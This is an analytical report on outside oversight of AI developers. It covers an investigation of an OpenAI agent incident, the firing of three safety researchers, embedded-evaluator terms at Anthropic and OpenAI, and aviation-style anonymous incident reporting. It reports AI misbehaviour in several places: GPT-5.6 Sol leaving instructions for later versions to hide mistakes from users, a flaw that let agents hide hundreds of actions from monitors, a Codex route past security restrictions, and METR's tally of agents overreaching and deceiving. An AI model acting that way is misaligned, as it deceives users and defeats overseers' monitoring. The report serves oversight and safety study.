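The most visible cut was to the agents' chains of thought. The investigators' private report to OpenAI had quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. Much of the inquiry was about what the agents were thinking, and a paraphrase contains the investigator's interpretation. METR admitted that it was unsure what parts of some passages meant, and readers could not check its paraphrases against the original words.

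OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, some figures on the size of the transcripts, and technical details about how the test machines reset themselves. METR judged the reset details not material to understanding the incident. It marked the cut about training but did not say there how much the cut mattered. In one chart, METR warned that it might have rounded some numbers and deliberately did not describe how.

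METR stated at the top of the report that, except where it explicitly noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing further that was important to the report's conclusions. METR explained that this statement was about important redactions that it and OpenAI could not agree on how to describe in the text. Readers therefore have to go through the notes in the body to find out what is missing, and the statement doesn't rule out that one of those gaps is important.

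Some of the gaps came from the rules on access. The logs stayed in OpenAI's offices, so the investigators could not consult them again while writing elsewhere. In a few places, METR noted that it had added an anecdote after leaving and could not confirm how it ended.

METR also wrote that a damaging report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this concern had affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by its substantive conclusions, praised OpenAI's staff as forthcoming, and called the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation after demanding such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and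 editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents, required by law if companies would not grant them voluntarily.

Both views have merit: the inquiry produced facts that nobody outside OpenAI would otherwise have had, and every extension of it was a favour.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October, five weeks after the report came out, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood inquiry, and Balesni had also worked on the company's investigation of the hack. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so safety work can catch up, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

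The dismissals followed a leak investigation. In September, the press had covered Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly makes its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI's security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with the outside researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

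The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* identified the outsider as Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, which summarised the same reporting, said the person's identity had not been revealed. The fired researchers deny the leak.

They also say that OpenAI never explained in writing what they had done wrong. Korbak was told verbally that the reason was "the way I communicated with METR", and replied publicly that talking to METR had been the job. Korbak believes the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI complained that Balesni had talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied a leak of intellectual property, which Balesni denies. According to the Associated Press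 (2026), the three later published a letter stating that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang said that OpenAI cited access to an executive's email, and that this access dated from earlier work and the IT department had failed to remove it when asked.

OpenAI rejects the charge of retaliation. In a statement on 9 October, which The Indian Express (2026) printed in full, its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They also cited a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. They said the decisions were unrelated to raising safety concerns and that OpenAI had never fired anyone for doing so. The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It gave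 no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. METR declined to comment.

Outsiders can't settle this from the public evidence. OpenAI may have good reasons that it can't fairly or legally publish, but a company that wanted to punish critics could describe its reasons in the same general terms. Disappearing messages would worry most companies looking for a leak, but they are also an ordinary privacy setting. thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI had not said whether it ever told the three what the additional breach was.

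### Who may tell the intermediary what

The two sides agree on part of the story. Korbak was told that the breach of trust was dealing with a third party "through unsanctioned channels", and OpenAI's first statement referred to information handled outside established company procedures. Both descriptions could fit the same messages. The two sides still disagree about what the messages contained, and whether the researchers knew, or could have known, that they were going beyond what the company allowed.

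In their letter of 8 October, the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody would have to guess where the "shifting lines" were. They sent it to OpenAI's board members and its safety committees, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The letter mainly recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to bring in outside assessors and not use the firings as an excuse to drop it, preserve the ability to monitor its most advanced models, and continue to support open dialogue between its researchers and outsiders. OpenAI said that it strongly agreed with the recommendations, was finalising contracts with assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks.

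The terms METR published for the Hugging Face inquiry covered what the investigators could print but did not spell out what an OpenAI employee could tell them in conversation. This is a serious gap, because an intermediary learns a lot from staff, including which documents to ask for. Once an employee has told an evaluator a secret, the company can redact it from the report but can't do much about what the evaluator knows, so it may blame the employee.

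Written rules would help both sides. They would need to state which employees may speak to the intermediary, on which subjects and through which apps, whether anyone must keep a record, and whether the permission lasts after the report is out. Someone other than the employee's manager should probably rule on doubtful cases, and no one should lose their job over an honest mistake within the rules. OpenAI's statement promised to stay "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, but an employee can't rely on that without knowing what counts as one.

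The rules could also be too strict. If staff needed approval for every message, the company would in effect control what they said, and the intermediary might hear only the official account. A safer default is to let assigned employees share anything except listed categories. Anthropic adopted a version of this in October, when it told employees to share information with METR, with exceptions such as model architectures. The intermediary should also have the list, so it can tell the public which subjects staff could not discuss.

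Without such rules, the dismissals may hinder future inquiries even if OpenAI was right to fire all three. Its remaining employees know that the main contact for an outside investigation lost his job, and that the company cited sensitive information without saying publicly what it was. A cautious employee would tell the next evaluator as little as possible. Wang said that employees might now be too afraid to tell auditors what was really going on.

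## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The investigators of the Hugging Face incident spent six days in OpenAI's offices and had to ask for each new batch of data. An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access to its internal systems and staff. By late November 2026, Anthropic had embedded METR staff in this way, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations for more limited versions of the role. Both companies had promised the access in September, before working out what it would include.

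### The September pledges

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Embedded evaluators were the first step in his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. It makes sense to start there, because rivals are unlikely to trust each other's promises to slow down if nobody outside can see what each company is doing.

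Reuters reported that Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access" too. A few days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". It added that companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, and that companies should be able to protect sensitive information. Those conditions shaped what OpenAI later signed more than Altman's promise of "employee-like access" did.

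Late that month, President Donald Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with four safety measures, including independent evaluation. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as the companies that signed. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains nothing on how the evaluations should work, so a company could satisfy it with almost any outside review.

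More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in which evaluators set out their own minimum conditions: independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. METR followed in October with a proposal for assessing developers from the inside. It covers three subjects: how a company's AI agents have misbehaved and whether training may be hiding worse problems, whether the agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

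### The argument over publication

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, which was more control than their September statements had suggested. One measure under discussion to prevent leaks would have barred an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, making it hard for a small field of evaluators to cover the whole industry.

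Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. Technology companies commonly impose such terms on the firms they work with. But most of the interesting evidence in a safety assessment is confidential, so a consent clause can let the company block its publication.

Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. One of Reuters' sources agreed that Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October.

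OpenAI replied that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. But in a pilot that summer, described below, evaluators could not disclose this.

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

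### Anthropic's terms and its three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees received roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's employees may share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, except for a few categories of information.

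Clubic reported that Anthropic withholds details of the models' architecture because it fears leaks by evaluators who may also work for other companies, but that it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR also keeps the team separate from the rest of its staff. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

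METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them and can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This is a clear improvement on the general veto Anthropic held over METR's reviews that spring.

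How much the public gains will depend on which categories of information Anthropic can redact. UA.News lists customer data, legally privileged material and architecture. Anthropic mostly keeps these from METR already, so it would have little to redact under those categories. The list is probably incomplete, since Anthropic has also described information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive. A category as broad as "training" could cover a large share of the evidence about whether a model is safe.

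METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Those in the top tier also get employee-like access, with similar publication rights.

SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It had published a pilot review of an earlier risk report before working on its chapter of the August report, and Reuters reported that Anthropic would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards. Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is harder to assign to a tier. Anthropic announced Faculty as its first embedded evaluator in September, before deciding what Faculty could see or how it would report. By mid-October, the planned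 work covered model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. But Anthropic described all its partnerships other than METR's as early, with more limited access and publication rights. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face.

There is a reasonable case for tiers, because a company takes a risk when it shows its secrets to an evaluator it doesn't know, and a small first project lets each side learn how the other works. The problem is that Anthropic decides who moves up. Evaluators in the lowest tier have the least freedom to criticize Anthropic, since they need its permission to publish a harsh review. They also have the most reason to be polite, since they need its approval to get better access next time.

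Anthropic's own conditions for a good evaluator are expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. The lowest tier doesn't meet the condition on freedom to publish. Expertise includes being able to tell when a test has failed, for example because a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims.

Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admitted that the parallel was imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thought the comparison worked against the company. Large banks get teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades, while METR's six people have to keep up with an entire company's documents and design their own tests. Krell has a point about the size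 of the team, although METR could use AI to read some of the documents, as the Hugging Face investigators did. The bigger difference is probably that bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the pilot assessors and sets out protocols, such as those for the secure on-site environment, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI said assessors would have access to some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needed.

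Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will study subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. OpenAI had found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol left instructions for later versions of itself to hide mistakes and unwanted behaviour from users.

Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. OpenAI can limit access for security, technical or intellectual property reasons.

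Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the remaining questions, and will say which questions it couldn't assess. According to terms that thezvi quoted, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess those conclusions.

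METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. METR can sample checkpoints from the run and examine records of the model's attempts and of what the monitors caught. It sets its own priorities within those limits. This work is more directly relevant to how misbehaviour arises in training, a question OpenAI had excluded from the Hugging Face inquiry. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. The two organisations had also preliminarily agreed on a second, wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but had not yet settled its scope. Neither assessment covers how much AI is speeding up OpenAI's research, the third subject in METR's proposal.

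Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It will see selected public and unreleased models, the tests and their results, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. It can't publicly disclose its findings about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations intend to run a follow-on assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would also cover how test results affect decisions to release a model. That would be valuable because a good test does little for safety if the company can ignore its result.

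Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, will study the internal workings of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. thezvi thought this looked a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an outsider who wants a check on the company should give it less weight than the other three.

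### When an employee tells an evaluator something

The dismissals in October had left OpenAI's staff unsure what they could tell an outside evaluator. Apollo's agreement partly addresses this by limiting what Apollo can publish. Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI provides a *company attestation*, a formal statement confirming a particular fact. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

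Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitor on one team's AI agents for two weeks in the spring. This would matter for Apollo's claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, because an attempt in those two weeks might have gone unnoticed. Apollo can't simply publish the engineer's remark, so it asks OpenAI to attest to the monitoring gap. If OpenAI agrees, Apollo can report the gap and cite OpenAI's attestation.

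Apollo could also look for the gap in the monitoring records. If they showed that the monitor had been off for those two weeks, Apollo wouldn't need an attestation, though OpenAI could still ask it to redact confidential details. If OpenAI declined to attest and Apollo couldn't get the records, Apollo could report the refusal and say that its conclusion about internal use was weaker as a result. Readers would know that something was missing but might not learn that a monitor had been off.

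Some rule of this kind is sensible. Engineers can be wrong about what happened on another team, and a company shouldn't have to answer in public for every rumour in its offices. A signed statement is also better evidence than an anonymous remark, because the company takes a risk if it signs something false and readers can hold it to its words later.

The weakness is that OpenAI learns from a request for an attestation that somebody has talked. If only a few people knew about the monitor, OpenAI could probably guess who, and after the dismissals an engineer might well decide that the remark wasn't worth the risk. Apollo could reduce this problem by requesting many attestations at once, including some on matters that no employee had raised. METR's 2025 checklist for Anthropic used roughly the opposite order, with the company giving its answers before METR sought interviews with staff. That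 puts employees at less risk, but a checklist covers only what the evaluator already knows to ask about.

OpenAI also limits Apollo's conversations by approving a list of employees who may talk to the assessors. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and can use a set process to get company statements about things they have learned informally. This would help an assessor who wants to meet a particular engineer, but it wouldn't do much for an engineer who wants to warn an assessor about a manager.

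### How deep the access goes

"Employee-like access" is a vague phrase. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) had already proposed a more exact way to describe what evaluators get, using three access levels. At the lowest, evaluators have "black-box" access, which lets them send a model requests and read its answers, and minimal information about the model. At the middle level, they have partial access to the model's workings and substantial information. At the highest, they have "white-box" access, which lets them examine the model's internals directly, and comprehensive information.

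By this measure, most of the new arrangements sit around the middle level. OpenAI gives Apollo, METR and Transluce unreleased models or training checkpoints and a good deal of information, but only within their agreed subjects. METR's team at Anthropic gets much broader information, but falls short of the highest level because architecture is excluded by default. Goodfire probably has the deepest technical access, since it studies the models' internals, but its work is the least meant for the public.

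Charnock and colleagues designed the levels for tests of what a model can do. The levels are less useful for describing an evaluator's position inside a company, which also depends on whom the evaluator may talk to and what it may publish. Anthropic and OpenAI differ most on these last two points.

| Power | What Anthropic keeps with METR | What OpenAI keeps with its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Little, since METR chooses its methods and criteria | Agreement on each assessor's subject before work starts |
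| Access | Customer data, legally privileged material and, by default, model architecture | Choice of models, data and approved staff for each assessment |
| Attribution | No announced power beyond redaction | Choice of whether to attest to facts that Apollo learns from staff |
| Publication | Redactions in narrow, predefined categories, with no veto | Redaction of confidential information; no public results from Transluce on internal-only models |
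| Withdrawal | Participation is voluntary | Participation is voluntary, and the Apollo and Transluce pilots end after a set period |
| Consequences | All decisions about what to change | All decisions about what to change |

### The dispute over Altman's pledge

Critics of OpenAI's programme mostly welcomed the four assessors but objected to the terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said that employees help an evaluator find its blind spots.

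Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why this was necessary given what Altman had already promised. Both have a grievance against the company, but anyone can check their main point against the published terms.

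Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whom thezvi quoted, found METR's assignment extremely narrow but considered the collaborations a reasonable first step. thezvi added that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This seems the most serious gap, because an employee with ordinary access might notice that a team had skipped a required test, while an assessor with a list of agreed questions about one training run probably wouldn't.

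Explaining its approach, OpenAI said that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it had developed its protocols with input from the assessors. It said it had tried to balance deep access against security and confidentiality while protecting the integrity of the assessments. It expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they mattered most for assessing key safety claims.

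These are good reasons to start with a pilot. An agreed scope lets the company prepare the right data and lets readers know exactly what the assessors covered. METR found in August how much time an inquiry can lose when the data isn't ready. But these reasons only justify a small first step, and Altman pledged more than that.

OpenAI presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The programme probably meets the accord, which is easy to meet, but so far it doesn't meet the pledge. OpenAI could still meet the pledge by giving assessors Slack access, a wider choice of staff and a mandate to check whether it keeps its commitments.

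### What evaluators have found from the inside

Evaluators had worked on short technical projects inside both companies before the September pledges. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI hosted a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research.

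The evaluators at OpenAI had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but worked under escort on devices that stayed in the building. They found a way agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from the monitors, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also found a possible way for agents running on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to bypass security restrictions and act with a user's full permissions. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

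This exercise produced a 61-page report for OpenAI and a broad summary for the public. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. Keeping working attack methods secret is sensible, but there is much less reason to hide whether anything was redacted. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

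The most important finding from inside either company came in November, when METR reported that Anthropic's pace of improvement had doubled. The assessment overlapped with the launch of the embedded programme, but Sam McCandlish of Anthropic described it in ETV Bharat as separate work that had begun well before. METR used internal benchmark scores, figures on computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, and worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who knew the subject well. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

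METR's central estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement of a doubling, relative to a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, was less precise, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

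Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explained that METR, which had inside access, reached a higher figure because it included models Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that three of these had finished training between July and October. Someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. thezvi considered that a valid reading of the public data, but thought it no longer held once the internal models were included.

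METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, though it was very uncertain about that figure. In informal polls on Slack, employees using Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR, which had criticised Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey in May, treated these polls as very weak evidence because people had answered them with little thought, and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

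The estimate could be too high or too low. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR also found no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this finding because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

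Outsiders can check only some of this, because Anthropic could redact anything from the roughly 100-page report and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to describe its level of access in general terms and to say whether its findings depended on redacted material. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

The terms Anthropic announced in October replace an unlimited right to redact with a list of categories. If those categories cover what is driving Anthropic's progress, a future report on the same subject might be no more open. Under the new terms, though, METR could at least say publicly that it thought Anthropic had removed too much.

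The report may also have consequences under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets risk thresholds, including one for a "dramatic acceleration" in progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, in Cotra's reading of both, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed that threshold. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but did not say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, and promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

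## Incident reports with the names removed, in aviation and AI

Anthropic and OpenAI have both named the evaluators working inside them, so readers know which company a finding is about. In US aviation, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report safety problems without their names reaching the regulator or the public. They send reports to NASA through its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA removes anything that could identify them and passes the rest to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, and to the industry. ASRS is therefore a deniable channel, and it has run for 50 years.

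### Why the regulator asked NASA to run it

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic control clearance and descended too early. Investigators found that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on the case for confidential reporting, the United pilots told their company, which warned all its other pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines.

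The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in the spring of 1975. But the FAA also enforces the rules, so a pilot who reported a mistake would be confessing to the agency that could suspend their licence. The FAA soon recognised that people wouldn't trust a scheme it ran itself, and asked NASA to act as an "honest broker". NASA had no power to punish anyone, and it wanted the reports for its own research on human error. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976) announced the change, and NASA took over on 15 April of that year. The FAA still funds the programme.

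The FAA gave up the raw reports but received warnings it might never have had otherwise. According to Charles Billings of NASA, ASRS received 1,464 reports in its first quarter and issued 130 alert bulletins. The FAA and others responded to 108 of the bulletins and were taking action on 70.

### How NASA handles a report

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, described a typical incident in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. While flying in California, Accascina briefly clipped a corner of the controlled airspace around a major airport. Another radio call had blocked part of the controller's instruction to stay out, and Accascina heard it as permission to enter. Nothing bad happened, but the same confusion could be dangerous on another day. Accascina reported the incident to NASA.

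A pilot reports an incident by filling in a form online or on paper. One part, the identification strip, holds the pilot's name and contact details, and the rest describes what happened. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that two analysts screen each report within five working days. They group reports of the same event and decide which ones need fuller analysis. If something is unclear, an analyst may phone the reporter, which is possible only because NASA still has the name at this stage.

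NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter as a receipt, without keeping a copy. The analysts delete anything else that could identify the reporter or other people involved. Reports that get the fuller analysis go into a public database in this form. NASA destroys the originals, after which it can no longer name the reporter.

If a report describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert, also without names, to whoever can fix it. In 2023, it alerted Los Angeles International Airport to a problem with taxiway markings. The airport replied that the area met standards. NASA couldn't order any changes, but the airport said it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge so that nobody would mistake the pavement for a taxiway in use.

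The airport didn't have to trust the anonymous report, because it could send someone to look at the pavement. An alert only has to be credible enough to be worth checking, so NASA can pass one on without proving every detail.

### Relief from penalties

Anonymity removes one reason to keep quiet, and the FAA adds a reason to speak up. Under the rules in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), someone who breaks an aviation regulation will escape a fine or a licence suspension if they meet four conditions:

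- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

A pilot can keep quiet about having filed a report unless the FAA opens a case, and then show the returned strip as proof. The FAA can still record that the pilot broke the rules and act on evidence from other sources. Except in cases of accidents or crimes, it can't use the report, or anything derived from it, for enforcement.

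NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, with the names attached. So the protection covers mistakes and near misses but not crashes. This seems sensible, because an amnesty for crashes would be hard to defend to the victims. Crash investigators also have wreckage and flight recorders to work with, whereas a near miss may leave no evidence except the crew's memory.

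The FAA wrote in 2021 that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. That record probably reassures a nervous pilot more than the wording of the rules does.

### What the reports can't show

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, up from about 400 in the early days, and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026, it received 8,846 reports, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 250 reports.

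The number of reports doesn't measure how dangerous flying is, because it depends on how many people fly, how many notice a problem and how many bother to report it. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic sharply reduced air travel. The offer of relief from penalties probably also skews the database towards incidents in which the reporter may have broken a rule, since a pilot who merely noticed a badly lit taxiway has less to gain from filing a report.

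NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample. Ten reports about a confusing chart are good evidence that the chart confuses people. But the FAA can't tell from those reports whether it confuses one crew in a hundred or one in a million, and a hazard that nobody has reported may still exist.

### What AI companies tell each other

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for AI developers, runs a channel for sharing safety information under a voluntary agreement its members signed in March 2025. The channel is meant to prevent what happened before the TWA crash, when one company learned of a danger and its competitors did not. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participating companies: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

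The agreement covers flaws in models, such as "jailbreaks" that get around their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to access a model without authorisation; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company may use what it receives only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing its models or improving its defences. This restriction matters because the companies compete, and a warning about what a model can do may also contain hints about how to build one.

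The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from early 2026, reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum planned to try the arrangement with companies outside its membership. It credits the sharing with concrete improvements in safety, but the update does not identify any specific flaw that a member fixed as a result, so outsiders have to take the claim on trust.

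The Forum describes the exchange as confidential, which is a weaker promise than anonymity, and doesn't include the public in it. It is as if United had sent its warning to five other airlines, which would have been a big improvement in 1974 but is much more limited than a database that any pilot can search. But secrecy is easier to justify for a working jailbreak than for a taxiway marking, because publishing the jailbreak could help people misuse the model.

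The Forum also wants to keep the reporting of near misses mostly voluntary. It argues that a broad legal duty to report would make serious incidents harder to spot among trivial ones and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance research organisation, instead recommends requiring companies to report near misses and piloting safe harbours for those that report early and candidly. It notes that California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

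The Forum's members have an obvious interest in narrow legal duties, but aviation gives their argument some support, since voluntary reporting has worked well there. It doesn't show that voluntary reporting is enough, because the FAA's programme leaves every existing reporting duty in place and ASRS supplements mandatory reports.

### Three tiers for biological safety tests

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* also proposes three tiers for how much to reveal about tests of whether an AI model could help someone create a biological threat.

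| Tier | Who receives the information | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general methods, models tested, main findings, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, researchers and other developers | Full descriptions of the threat, detailed methods and analysis, ways of enhancing the model for the test |
| 3 | Parties responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the model's developer | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets |

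Test results can move an item to a stricter tier. For example, a public report would normally name the models tested, but it should omit the name of any model with an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risks. Details of a vulnerability can circulate more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

In AI, the main reason for removing a name is to protect the public from people who would exploit the weakness, but it also spares the company embarrassment when the results are worst. Some experts wanted more openness when a test is meant to show that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability, because there is less to hide and outsiders need the details to check the claim. That is reasonable, but reassuring results would then come with more detail than alarming ones, so the full set of results would probably look worse than the public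 reports.

### METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR collected them for its Frontier Risk Report and adds new ones as it finds them. Of the 44 incidents, 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 came from public documents, and two were shared anonymously by companies in METR's 2026 pilot.

METR scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent did both. In five, it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. METR found no agent that effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

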